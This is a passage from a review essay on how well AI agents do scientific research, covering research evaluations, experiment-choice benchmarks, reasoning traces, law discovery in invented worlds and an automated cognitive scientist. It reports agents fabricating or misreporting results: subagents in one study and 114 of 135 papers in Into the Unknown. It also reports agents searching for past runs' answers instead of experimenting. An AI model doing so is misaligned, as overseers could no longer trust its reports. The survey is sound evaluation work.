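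The third problem was backtracking. Within 14 hours, the TabPFN agent had considered and discarded six approaches. It had more than 100 hours left and could have started a fresh subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but it wrote a paper on why the task couldn't be done. The instructions may partly explain this, because they required a paper and didn't allow the agent to give up. A similar pattern appears in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, where a critic raised between 21 and 26 points in each run and the research agent adopted most of them. In every run, the criticism changed the agent's measurements and comparisons but not its choice of question.

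The agents were also bad at managing resources. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent, although they could check the balance at any time. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a model trained on human writing is poor at estimating how much an agent can do in an hour.

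Finally, the agents forgot their instructions as the days passed. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without reading them. Each agent had received one paid review, but only one agent used it. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five.

The team found no sign that the agents had hidden or distorted experiments to make a paper look better. Subagents did make up or misreport results five times, but the main agent, which was instructed to double-check their work, caught every case.

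### The model, the scaffold or the test?

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. The reviewers had also worked on the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the study's leaders, acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that they are known for a particular position in the debate over whether AI will soon automate its own development. These are real weaknesses, but a hidden preference can't account for the specific faults the reviews identify, such as the circular measure and the leap from a few signals to all of them, which anyone can check.

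A bigger doubt concerns the scaffold. One reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay objected that budgeting, note-keeping and deciding when work is good enough are jobs for the scaffold as much as for the model. Some experts in a *Nature* news report from August likewise thought that tighter constraints would fix part of the problem. The team had tried to improve the scaffold by asking a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to revise it after some pilot runs, but Fable made sweeping changes based on a single example and didn't solve the main problems.

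The team also repeated the TabPFN experiment with a different model and scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Nearly all the same failures occurred, though this agent mismanaged its budget in the opposite way. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing the paper. It did better than Opus in one respect, finding a real dataset whose contents had shifted over time, whereas Opus had relied mostly on artificial shifts. The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw alone caused the failures. A scaffold designed for research might still do better, because the team put less effort into the Codex scaffold than into OpenClaw.

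All these models are now out of date. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation on more papers with newer models, and other groups have tested newer models in related ways.

In *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), 42 physicists turned their own research projects, which had taken them about 270 days on average, into 56 tasks. The agent receives the sort of brief that a supervisor might give at the start of a project, with no method, and has to produce numerical results and a paper. An attempt passes only if the numbers match the physicist's and the paper meets every requirement that the physicist marked as essential. *FrontierPhysics* tested 22 models, including GPT-6 Astra, three times on each task. The best configuration passed 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27%. After reading all of GPT-6 Astra's attempts, You, Ke and colleagues attributed the failures mainly to insufficiently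 rigorous reasoning and a lack of expert intuition, and less to gaps in knowledge or errors of execution.

This result is better than two rejections out of two, and it comes from far more attempts. However, the tasks are somewhat less open, because each has a known answer that a program can check, and the research behind 18 of them had already been published.

*Into the Unknown* (Kim, Geng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a shadow evaluation. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied a paper, an unpublished idea for following it up, and a list of conditions that any good follow-up must meet. Nine frontier agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because the paper claimed work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. Kirgis and colleagues had found no comparable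 integrity failures, perhaps because they told the main agent to double-check its subagents, or because the models differed. Nobody has yet run the comparison needed to distinguish these explanations.

### Choosing what to test

If execution is no longer the main obstacle, the next question is how well agents choose experiments. Researchers often call this skill taste, meaning the ability to judge which experiments are worth running before seeing the results. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested it in six models in October, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

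Each model received seven recent papers on language processing, with their code. For every paper, it proposed five experiments that could each run in 45 minutes on one GPU. For each experiment, it stated in advance what measurement would count as a positive outcome and gave the probability of getting it. It then ranked the five by how much they deserved to be run. Each model did this twice per paper, once alone and once as a team of two proposers, a critic and a lead. A separate agent then ran every experiment, even the lowest-ranked ones, so Kanke could see what the agents would have missed by following their own rankings. Three models judged the results.

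The agents proposed 415 experiments. The judges considered 194 of them sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that most researchers would not have thought of. About two thirds of all the experiments built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and one in 20 opened a new direction. The agents tended to propose similar experiments. For one paper, the four larger models produced eight sets of proposals, working alone and in teams, and all eight began with the same experiment.

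The agents' forecasts were decent. Kanke scored them by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Always predicting the overall frequency of positive outcomes scored 0.240, and the agents scored 0.192. But a fresh copy of the same model, which was given only the paper and the five proposals, did about as well. Searching the literature, reading the code and designing the experiment therefore did not measurably improve the agent's forecasts.

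The rankings were less useful. An agent's top-ranked experiment was also the judges' favourite 38% of the time, against 20% for a random pick. But the experiment it wrote down first was the judges' favourite about as often, so the 38% is weak evidence that agents can judge which experiments are worth running. Agents tended to start with the obvious experiments and then rank them highest. Their top-ranked experiments came out positive 47% of the time and their lowest-ranked 29%, so the agents seem to have favoured experiments that were likely to work, even though an experiment can be worth running because its outcome is hard to guess.

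A high rate of positive outcomes is a poor guide to quality for another reason. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed about two thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in unexpected ways. They also set stricter thresholds, and only 25% of their sound experiments came out positive, compared with 52% for the two Claude models. The judges still learned something about the hypothesis from half of the experiments with negative outcomes.

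Kanke didn't compare the agents with human researchers, so we don't know whether a scientist's first choice would beat 38%. All the judges were language models, including two of the models he tested. Since every experiment was going to run anyway, the agents had little reason to rank them carefully. Another benchmark, TasteVal, includes human experts, but it gives the model a fixed task with a score to reach, which requires a narrower skill than finding the question.

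Hall and Myers (2026) report a similar split in political science. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* compares the newest models with the published work of a leading scholar in the field. The models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### How to read an agent's reasoning

The evaluations above judge proposals or finished work. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) examines the steps in between, using more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains. Some domains, such as molecular simulation, have a known procedure that the agent has to carry out correctly, while others, such as identifying the ions in a solution, require it to form and test hypotheses.

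Each run leaves a trace, which is the full record of what the agent wrote, did and observed. For a balanced sample of traces, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) labelled each step with its role in the argument. It then drew arrows between related steps, for example from an observation to the hypothesis that it contradicts, and supported every label and arrow with a quotation from the trace. Here is how an invented trace from the ion task might look:

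| Step in the trace | Label |
|---|---|
| "The unknown ion may be silver" | Hypothesis |
| Adds hydrochloric acid, which should produce a white solid | Test |
| A white solid forms | Evidence |
| "This is consistent with silver" | Judgement |
| Adds ammonia, which should dissolve silver chloride | Test |
| The solid stays white and does not dissolve | Evidence |
| "It can't be silver, so it is probably lead" | Update |
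| Submits "lead" | Commitment |

This agent dropped its hypothesis because a test refuted it. If it had seen that the solid didn't dissolve and still submitted "silver", the trace would count as one in which the agent ignored evidence. Once the steps and arrows are in place, a program can search thousands of traces for such patterns.

Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the traces. In 53%, they proposed a hypothesis and never tested it. They revised a belief after a refutation in 26%, and ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis in only 7%.

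A correct final answer can hide these failures. Suppose the solution contains silver, and an agent adds the acid, sees the white solid and submits "silver" without further tests. It gets full marks, as a careful agent would. But lead also forms a white solid with hydrochloric acid, so the same agent would have said "silver" for a solution of lead. Its score therefore depends on which samples the examiner chose.

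An agent whose first guess is right has nothing to revise, so the 26% figure doesn't mean that agents ignored refutations in the other 74% of traces. Agents ignored evidence most often, in 82% of traces, on tasks with a known procedure. These were also the tasks they did best, so much of the evidence they ignored there was presumably unimportant. Human scientists ignore evidence too, and the study gives no comparable figure for them. The labelling seems reliable. On 25 traces, the model's labels matched those of human experts 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another.

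The agents' failures were most serious on the hypothesis-driven tasks. Even the best agents scored below 60% on the broadest versions of the ion task and of a task that required working out a molecule's structure. They were also inconsistent, with less than a 10% chance of getting the same task right four times in a row.

Ríos-García and colleagues then built a statistical model to predict which runs would succeed. The base model's reasoning ability, which they estimated from separate quiz questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds alone won't repair the agents' reasoning.

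That conclusion is stronger than these two numbers can support. The three base models ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and differed greatly in ability. The two scaffolds were both simple and differed mainly in how the agent wrote down its actions. A factor that barely varies can't explain much variation, just as diet will appear to have no effect on weight in a study of people who all eat the same diet. We can therefore infer little from the 1.5% about a system such as Kosmos, which has a shared store of findings and many specialised tasks.

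A second experiment supports the conclusion better. The researchers started some runs with the opening steps of an earlier run that had succeeded. In tasks with a known procedure, one or two good steps were enough to raise the success rate. In hypothesis-driven tasks, the agents improved only when they received all but the last step or two of the successful run, so good context did not get them to reason well for themselves. All three models are much older than the ones Kanke tested, and the same percentages may not hold for GPT-6 Astra.

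### Does it matter how an agent reached a result?

Ríos-García and colleagues also draw the philosophical conclusion that, until developers train models on the reasoning itself, the knowledge these agents produce "cannot be justified by the process that generated it".

One reply is that scientists can check a result without caring where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because of what it predicted. For example, it implies that replacing two of benzene's six hydrogen atoms with identical groups can give three different compounds, and chemists found three.

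The reply is correct but incomplete, and it is compatible with the quoted sentence, because a test can justify a result even if the way it was produced does not. But tests in most sciences are imperfect, and the less reliable the source, the more testing its results need. Suppose a careless agent proposes 100 hypotheses of which 10 are true, and a careful one proposes 100 of which 50 are true. A test detects 80% of true hypotheses and wrongly passes 5% of false ones. For the careless agent, 8 true hypotheses and 4.5 false ones pass on average, so a hypothesis that has passed is 64% likely to be true. For the careful agent, 40 true and 2.5 false ones pass, so the likelihood is 94%. A second, independent test would raise the careless agent's figure to 97%. More testing can therefore compensate for bad reasoning, but it requires another experiment for each hypothesis that passed the first test.

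A general claim always covers more cases than anyone has tested. The reasoning behind it then matters more, because people need it to judge how far to trust the claim in new conditions. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML conference, gives an example from particle physics. A coding agent tried to rediscover a known quantity for telling particles apart, using simulated data. In 4 of 20 attempts, and in 4 of 8 with two other models, it reached a result that looked right through reasoning that failed when conditions changed. All eight results would have passed a check under the original conditions.

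Checking from outside also requires an honest record. The 135 papers in *Into the Unknown* often reported experiments that never took place, so a reader could not have verified them from their text alone.

Agents may be able to take over some of this work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories posted studies to a shared server and reviewed one another. Most of the studies involved small language models, so anyone could check a result by running the code, and the agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Maier concludes that agents are reliable checkers when they run the code, but that they produced few new ideas. Running the code would also have confirmed every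 number in the TabPFN paper, but Nguyen objected to what the agent had concluded from those numbers.

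## Can agents work out general laws in worlds they have never seen?

Agents can sometimes discover an unfamiliar law, but more often they find only part of it, or a formula that holds only under the conditions they tried. Most of the evidence comes from simulated worlds with invented laws. Real laws make a poor test because they appear many times in a language model's training data. A model that produces Newton's law of gravitation from a table of orbits may have recognised the planets and recalled the law. In an invented world, it has to experiment, and researchers can check its answer against the law they invented.

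### A network that predicted orbits without gravity

An influential early study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a neural network rather than an agent. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets circling a sun. The planets obeyed Newton's laws, but the network was given only their positions, so it could not have recalled the laws from text. It learned to predict orbits that were not in its training data, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

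The team then tested whether the network had also learned Newtonian mechanics. In Newton's theory, a planet's future depends on its state, meaning the positions, velocities and masses involved. The researchers made up 100 small tasks whose answers depended only on the state, trained the network briefly on a few examples of each, and examined its answers for other orbits. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics would treat similar states alike, but this one often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

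They also trained it to output the gravitational force on each planet. To find the law its answers followed, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. None was close to Newton's law, and one was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a mass.

Part of this test was harder than it looks, because the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but almost nothing about that mass can be inferred from the orbit. The mass cancels out, as it does in the derivation of Kepler's law. Even a perfect physicist who saw only the orbits could have recovered little more than the acceleration. But that physicist would still have found that it falls with the square of the distance, and three of the network's five formulas did not contain the distance at all.

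Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to the network's design. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, which it did badly. Liu's team gave a similar network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions it received. With 100 positions, the network's internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, it encoded the force better than the ellipse. The first network was predicting the next position by continuing a curve, as Kepler might have done, while the second was calculating it from the forces, as Newton would have. The Keplerian network made better predictions because a long stretch of orbit averages out the noise.

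So a transformer can represent force after all, at least in this simpler setting, where every sun had the same mass. But people supplied the crucial idea. Liu and colleagues knew that in Newtonian mechanics two successive positions are enough to predict the next, so they limited the network to two. They then looked inside it for a quantity that physicists had already named. The network never stated a law, but agents built on language models can, and in more recent tests they are asked to.

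### Altered laws and hidden rules

NewtonBench, from late 2025, tests agents on altered versions of known laws. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes it as 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an altered law of gravitation. The agent chooses two masses and a distance, receives the force, and repeats this until it can propose an equation. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that frontier models solved about 30% of the complex tasks, and that a small amount of noise halved their performance. As with BACON, people had already chosen the variables, and *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) describes NewtonBench as a setting in which the agent knows from the start which ones matter.

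*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026), from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, describes a system called Albert and five virtual worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five rules, which make experiments turn out quite differently from the same experiments on Earth.

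Albert divides the work among several agents. An Explorer makes the first observations with the world's three to six instruments. A Theorist proposes hypotheses and experiments, a Director chooses an experiment, and a Technician carries it out. These three repeat the cycle until the Director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. If the record of experiments gets too long for the model to read, a Chronicler condenses it.

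The results varied by world. GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. Still, scores had risen a lot over the previous six months, and both models are now out of date.

The scoring was generous in two ways. First, ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept the best run. A model with a 50% chance of finding all the rules in one run would find them all at least once in three runs 87.5% of the time. Second, wrong extra rules did not lower the score. A scientist who received eight rules, five of them correct, would have to work out which three to discard, but Albert's score would be the same as for a list of only the five correct ones. However, a partly correct rule earned no credit.

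An invented world also rules out recall only if agents have no access to the answer. In early runs, some agents looked for records of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments, so ARIA isolated the runs from one another. ARIA also keeps the rules secret so that they don't end up in training data. This is sensible, but outsiders therefore can't judge how hard the worlds are.

### Scoring predictions and explanations separately

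DiscoverPhysics, the benchmark that Wiemann and colleagues released in May 2026, has 22 worlds of moving particles. Some have forces that fade unusually fast or reverse direction over time, and others contain invisible particles. In each of up to 16 rounds, the agent places test particles and observes their slightly noisy tracks. It then submits a short explanation of the world's physics and a program that predicts motion.

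The prediction score measures how far the program's answers are from the true positions of particles that the agent never saw. For the explanation score, a language model compares the agent's text with a marking scheme written by people. To pass a world, an agent needs a prediction error below 10% of the natural variation in the particles' positions and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Each of the 11 models made five attempts at every world, and these two did best:

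| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average explanation score | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Average prediction error | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Attempts that passed | 26% | 22% |
| Worlds passed at least once in five attempts | 11 of 22 | 8 of 22 |

The model that predicted best was therefore not the one that explained best, but the difference in explanation scores is within the margin of error. The effect of additional experiments is better evidence that the two skills differ. GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after about four rounds, while its predictions kept improving. Opus 4.7 kept improving at both up to 16 rounds. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a formula early and then tune its constants.

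The published figures also show that good predictions sometimes came with poor explanations. GPT-5.5 made 55 attempts in the benchmark's 11 public worlds, and its predictions were accurate enough to pass in 35 of them. But only about 24 of its 110 attempts across all 22 worlds passed on both prediction and explanation. Even if all 24 were in the public worlds, at least 11 of the 35 accurate attempts must have failed on explanation.

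One of the worlds shows how this can happen. A fixed particle attracts a moving one, but the attraction is screened, which means that it dies away much faster at long range than gravity does. The force between protons and neutrons behaves somewhat like this. In this two-dimensional world, the force is proportional to K₁(r/2), where r is the distance and K₁ is a standard mathematical function that shrinks almost exponentially when r is large. An agent running on DeepSeek-R1 proposed that the force is proportional to 1/r^1.5. The table compares the two formulas, with each force set to 1 at distance 2:

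| Distance | True force | Agent's formula | Agent's formula ÷ true force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 2.83 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0.021 | 0.125 | 6 |
| 16 | 0.00026 | 0.044 | 171 |

Between distances 1 and 2, the agent's power law and the true formula agree to within 3%, too close to tell apart with noisy data. A power law can match almost any smooth curve over a short range if the agent is free to choose its exponent and strength. But at distance 16, this power law gives a force 171 times too strong. In three test cases, the agent's predictions were typically off by 0.1 to 0.4 units of distance, a moderate error. The agent's explanation scored 3 out of 10 because it missed the screening, so a reader would not know to expect almost no force far away.

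An explanation score can also be unfair. In a different world, an agent running on Qwen3.5 proposed an inverse-square force, and its predictions were almost exact. The judge gave its explanation 5 out of 10 because it hadn't identified the "fractional Laplacian", the mathematical operator from which the designers had derived the force. But in two dimensions, a fractional Laplacian of order one half produces an inverse-square force with a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.159, and the agent's fitted constant was 0.17. If the designers used that order, as seems likely from these numbers, the agent had the right law and lost half its marks for not saying where it came from.

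### When nobody says that a law has changed

In all these tests, the agent knows there is a law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed that hint. It put 12 models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and told them, "Explore freely and report what you learn". In 14 versions of the room, the designers had changed one law of physics. For example, heavier objects might fall more slowly. A 15th version had ordinary physics. The agent had up to 100 turns to push, throw and carry objects or build its own apparatus.

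A report counted as a discovery only if it identified the whole law, including the objects and conditions the law applied to, and the agent's recorded experiments supported every claim. GPT-6 Astra met this standard in 7 of its 42 runs (16.7%), and the other 11 models never did.

Astra's experiments supported its claims in 97.6% of its reports, but only 19.0% of the reports contained the complete law. In one room, where red balls attract one another, Astra established that the balls it tested did so, but not how the pull changed with distance or whether other red balls would behave the same way.

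Claude Opus 5, by contrast, identified the right law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports had full experimental support. The rules may partly explain this, since one unsupported claim was enough to fail a report. Opus 5 also used more than twice as many turns as Astra, so it had more to make claims about. The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, a language model from the same company as Astra.

The records show that investigating an unexpected observation can mean interrupting a plan. In one room, a constant force drives the red ball north, but any push or throw switches the force off for a while. Astra was holding the blue ball for a planned collision when the red one started moving by itself. Astra postponed the collision, timed the delay and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but continued with its original plan.

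Astra could also choose an experiment that separated two explanations. In another room, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided. They might have been swapping colours, or each might have been flipping to the other colour. Astra therefore collided two red balls, which would turn blue if balls flipped. They stayed red, which is consistent with swapping.

In other runs, Yang and colleagues told Astra that the laws might be different, asked it to find any changes, and gave it a clue about each room. With this help, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%. Raising the limit to 500 turns made no difference because it still stopped after about 40. When it could not build apparatus, it made discoveries in 4.8% of runs.

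False alarms were also common. Across the 12 models, the judge rejected 36% of the reports on the ordinary room, either because they claimed a law had changed or because they explained ordinary physics without adequate support. One model pushed a ball that was already moving and concluded that a decorative grey tile had low friction.

### A theory that needs a new concept

An agent in the altered room can describe the new law with concepts it already has, such as red, north and push, but some discoveries require a new concept. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can form one, using a world of five linked areas containing 36 objects. A tutorial teaches that every object is a separate individual that works at its own rate, which is exactly right within the tutorial. Later, most of the objects fall silent at the end of every cycle, and the agent has to explain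 why.

The hidden law is that several objects can belong to one individual, which acts through them one at a time, like one operator running several machines. Certain maintenance acts move an object from one individual to another. After the scheduled maintenance at the end of each cycle, all 36 objects belong to only nine individuals, so most have to wait for a turn. The instruments and instructions contain no reference to the shared individuals, so the agent has to come up with the idea itself. It gets 200 actions, and near the end it must predict three instrument readings after an intervention it has never seen.

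Li and colleagues divided the route to the law into 18 findings and made four versions of the world, which gave the agent a document describing the law in general terms, records from different areas already lined up for comparison, both, or neither. Eleven models played each version 12 times.

Without the document, agents abandoned the tutorial's theory in 46% of runs on average, but none proposed the hidden individuals or redescribed the world in terms of them. With it, they intervened about three times as often but made only one more of the 18 findings. Lining up the records added about half a finding. No agent predicted all three readings correctly within 200 actions, although a script programmed with where to look can collect the necessary evidence in 39 actions.

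Two newer systems, using their developers' own scaffolds, did better than the 11 models. Claude Fable 5.1 made 7.6 findings per run and GPT-6 Astra made 7.1, while the 11 models averaged 3.5 on the same versions of the puzzle. In five of its eight runs without the document, Fable redescribed the world's variables in the way the hidden law requires, though it never named the hidden property that ties objects together. With 600 actions and both kinds of help, it predicted all three readings correctly once.

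Li and colleagues think agents struggle to turn accumulated evidence into a new description of the world. Their counts suggest that agents also struggle to collect the evidence in the first place. In only 11 of 512 runs with the baseline scaffold did agents collect all the evidence for any one of the three conceptual changes that the law requires, and they stated the change in six of those 11. The two problems are hard to separate, because without the new concept agents may not have known what evidence to gather. People haven't played the game under test conditions, so we don't know how many of them would solve it.

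### Which step fails most often?

Noticing that something is odd is rarely the main obstacle when an agent knows it is looking for a law. Wiemann and colleagues examined the 50 attempts by their two best models that failed to predict well enough on the public worlds, and attributed only one to missing the relevant signal in the data. They also gave each failure a main cause:

| What the agent failed to do | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
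|---|---|---|
| Consider the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Handle near-collisions in its program | 2 | 8 |
| Choose experiments that separate rival hypotheses | 8 | 1 |
| Write code that matched its own reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| Tell a real effect from noise | 4 | 0 |
| Act on warning signs when fitting constants | 2 | 2 |
| Judge when to stop experimenting | 3 | 0 |

Opus 4.7 did the classification itself, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. The table also leaves out attempts that predicted well but explained badly. Still, the most common cause is clear in individual attempts. In a world with ten invisible sources of attraction, neither model ever proposed that anything was hidden. GPT-5.5 instead added an imaginary central trap to its equation, with five adjustable constants, and still predicted badly. In one attempt, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration nearly seven times too large for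 the visible particles and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion.

Noticing signs of a hidden law matters more when nobody has told the agent that one exists. Gemini, for example, ignored the moving ball. But Astra failed in more than 70% of runs even when Yang's team gave it the task and a clue.

Agents most often fail to state the complete law with its limits. The clearest evidence comes from Astra, one of the newest models tested, which scored 97.6% for support but 19.0% for correctness on the same reports. Often the limits were missing because the agent had not run the experiment that would have revealed them. For example, Astra needed to compare several distances to find out how the attraction between red balls depends on distance, but it didn't, even though it had about 60 turns left.

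A better scaffold may help with this. Yu and colleagues studied the failures of a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on NewtonBench and a chemistry benchmark. In about a quarter of them, the agent kept its hypothesis after recognising that the evidence contradicted it. Their scaffold keeps a list of hypotheses with the evidence for and against each, and makes the agent review the list before submitting an answer. On NewtonBench, this raised accuracy by up to a fifth over the best alternative. But in UltraDiscovery, three other scaffolds with similar aims each added less than half a finding.

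### From simulated worlds to nature

Success in these worlds shows that an agent can work out a law from experiments when a short law exists and the experiments are easy to run. An agent in DiscoverPhysics can repeat measurements freely, its instruments stay calibrated, and the noise follows a simple, known pattern. It also knows that there is a law to find. In real research, experiments may be hard to run, the data may not follow a simple law, and researchers have no known answer against which to check whether a theory is complete.

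Agents can still rely partly on recall in invented worlds. Many of the worlds in DiscoverPhysics borrow ideas from real physics, including dark matter, extra dimensions and the ether, so a model trained on physics textbooks can try known ideas one after another. Human physicists do this too, and familiarity with an idea isn't enough, since neither of the two best models proposed dark matter in the world that contained it. But success in these worlds is weaker evidence that an agent could come up with an idea that no textbook contains.

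Failure in a simulation doesn't reliably predict failure in nature either. A model's knowledge of physics usually helps in real research but can mislead it when the law is invented. Kosmos, for example, got much of its explanation of the cooled mice from published papers. An agent might therefore do better on a real problem close to existing knowledge than in a simulated world, and worse on one that requires a new concept. Research on human behaviour allows a more realistic test, because the data come from real people and scientists have already proposed theories to compare with the machine's.

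## How do machine-made theories compare with those of human scientists?

In the few direct tests so far, theories from language models have predicted results about as accurately as theories from individual scientists, and sometimes more accurately. The models' theories also tend to be longer and much more similar to one another than the scientists' theories. Most of this evidence comes from psychology and social science, where experiments are inexpensive and established theories are available for comparison.

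### Two theories and one choice

*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system that invents theories of human decisions and tests them on people in a closed loop. In each simple decision, a participant sees two fictitious products, each with ratings from several experts, and picks the one that seems better. A percentage next to each expert gives the probability that this expert's rating points to the better product.

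Psychologists already had several theories of how people make such choices. According to "take-the-best", people follow the most accurate expert who rates the two products differently, and ignore the rest. According to "tallying", they count the good ratings. According to "weighted adding", they multiply each rating by the expert's accuracy and add up the results. Here is a choice on which the theories disagree:

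| Expert's accuracy | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 0 | 1 |
| 70% | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |

Take-the-best predicts A, because the most accurate expert prefers it. Weighted adding predicts B, because 0.8 + 0.7 is more than 0.9, and tallying also predicts B. If the experts judge independently, the odds in favour of B are only 28 to 27, so we can learn from the choice how a person decides, but almost nothing about how good the decision is.

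AutoCog starts with two rival theories. Each has a description in words and a short program that turns ratings into the probability of each choice. Every cycle then has four steps:

1. Two agents, one for each theory, design an experiment in which their own theory should do better, and a statistic to measure the difference. One such statistic is how often people choose what take-the-best predicts. AutoCog tries the experiment on simulated participants first, to check that 25 people would be enough to tell the theories apart.
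2. For each of the two experiments, 25 people do the task online.
3. Another agent compares the results with what each theory predicted. It decides whether the weaker theory needs a new program or a complete replacement.
4. An agent writes up to ten candidates for the revision. AutoCog simulates them on all the experiments so far and keeps the one with the smallest average error.

### Recovering a hidden strategy

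Jagadish and colleagues first tested AutoCog on simulated participants whose strategy they knew. They gave it two of the three textbook theories and generated the choices with the third. When the simulated choices contained no noise, the better of AutoCog's two final theories after five cycles predicted choices about as well as the true strategy did. Noise made the strategy harder to recover. A language model rated how closely the theories' mechanisms resembled the true one. The average rating fell from 0.70 out of 1 without noise to 0.53 when about three in eight choices departed from the strategy.

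All three textbook theories appear in a language model's training data, so the team also tested AutoCog on six odd strategies. It found the exact mechanism in at least two of three runs for four of them: alternating between A and B, repeating the previous answer, choosing at random, and following the least accurate expert. For the other two, relying on a single expert and going against the majority, it needed up to 20 cycles and still matched the behaviour better than it matched the mechanism.

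The choice of experiments mattered a lot. With its own designs, AutoCog recovered the "repeat" strategy in all three runs and the "least accurate expert" strategy in two of three. When the team replaced those designs with random ones, AutoCog never recovered either strategy, though it still recovered take-the-best in all three runs. Agents in simulated worlds often stop before running the experiment that would separate two explanations, whereas AutoCog's scaffold starts every cycle with such an experiment.

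### Ten experiments with 250 people

The first human run began with take-the-best and weighted adding, and used ratings of 0 or 1. Over five cycles, 250 people took part and were paid 80 cents each. The researchers measured a theory's error as the mean squared difference, across pairs of products, between the predicted and actual shares of people who chose B. The error of AutoCog's best theory fell from 0.093 after the first cycle to 0.0097 after the fifth. Based on the square roots of these errors, a typical prediction was off by about 30 percentage points at first and 10 at the end.

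The winning theory is that people weight the ratings by accuracy, but distort the accuracies by raising them to a power. The exponent differs from person to person. For the choice in the table above, it has this effect:

| Exponent | Total for A | Total for B | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | B |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 + 0.70 = 1.50 | B |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.51 + 0.34 = 0.86 | B |
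| 5 | 0.59 | 0.33 + 0.17 = 0.50 | A |

An exponent of 0 gives tallying, 1 gives weighted adding, and a large exponent gives take-the-best. AutoCog therefore turned three rival theories into special cases of one formula, a kind of unification that scientists value. However, the formula doesn't explain why people distort the accuracies or why they differ.

The tenfold fall in error also makes the theory look better than it is, because the same ten experiments had guided AutoCog's choice of theory. On data from a 2014 study that AutoCog had not used, the new theory's error was 0.038, against 0.054 for weighted adding, an improvement of about 30% that is not large compared with the uncertainty in the two figures. The formula was also not entirely new. Two earlier AI-assisted projects had found similar ones, although they appeared too late to be in the training data of the Gemini model that AutoCog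 ran on.

### A new claim about people

In a second run, the ratings could take several values, such as 0 to 5. AutoCog started from take-the-best and tallying, discarded both within two cycles, and ended with a theory of diminishing returns, in which a rise from 0 to 1 affects people's choices more than a rise from 4 to 5.

Suppose four experts give product A the ratings 1, 4, 2 and 2, and product B the ratings 0, 5, 2 and 2. If the experts are equally accurate, weighted adding gives a tie, since both products total 9. But if people respond to something like the square root of a rating, A's advantage on the first rating is worth 1 and B's advantage on the second is worth only 0.24, so they should prefer A.

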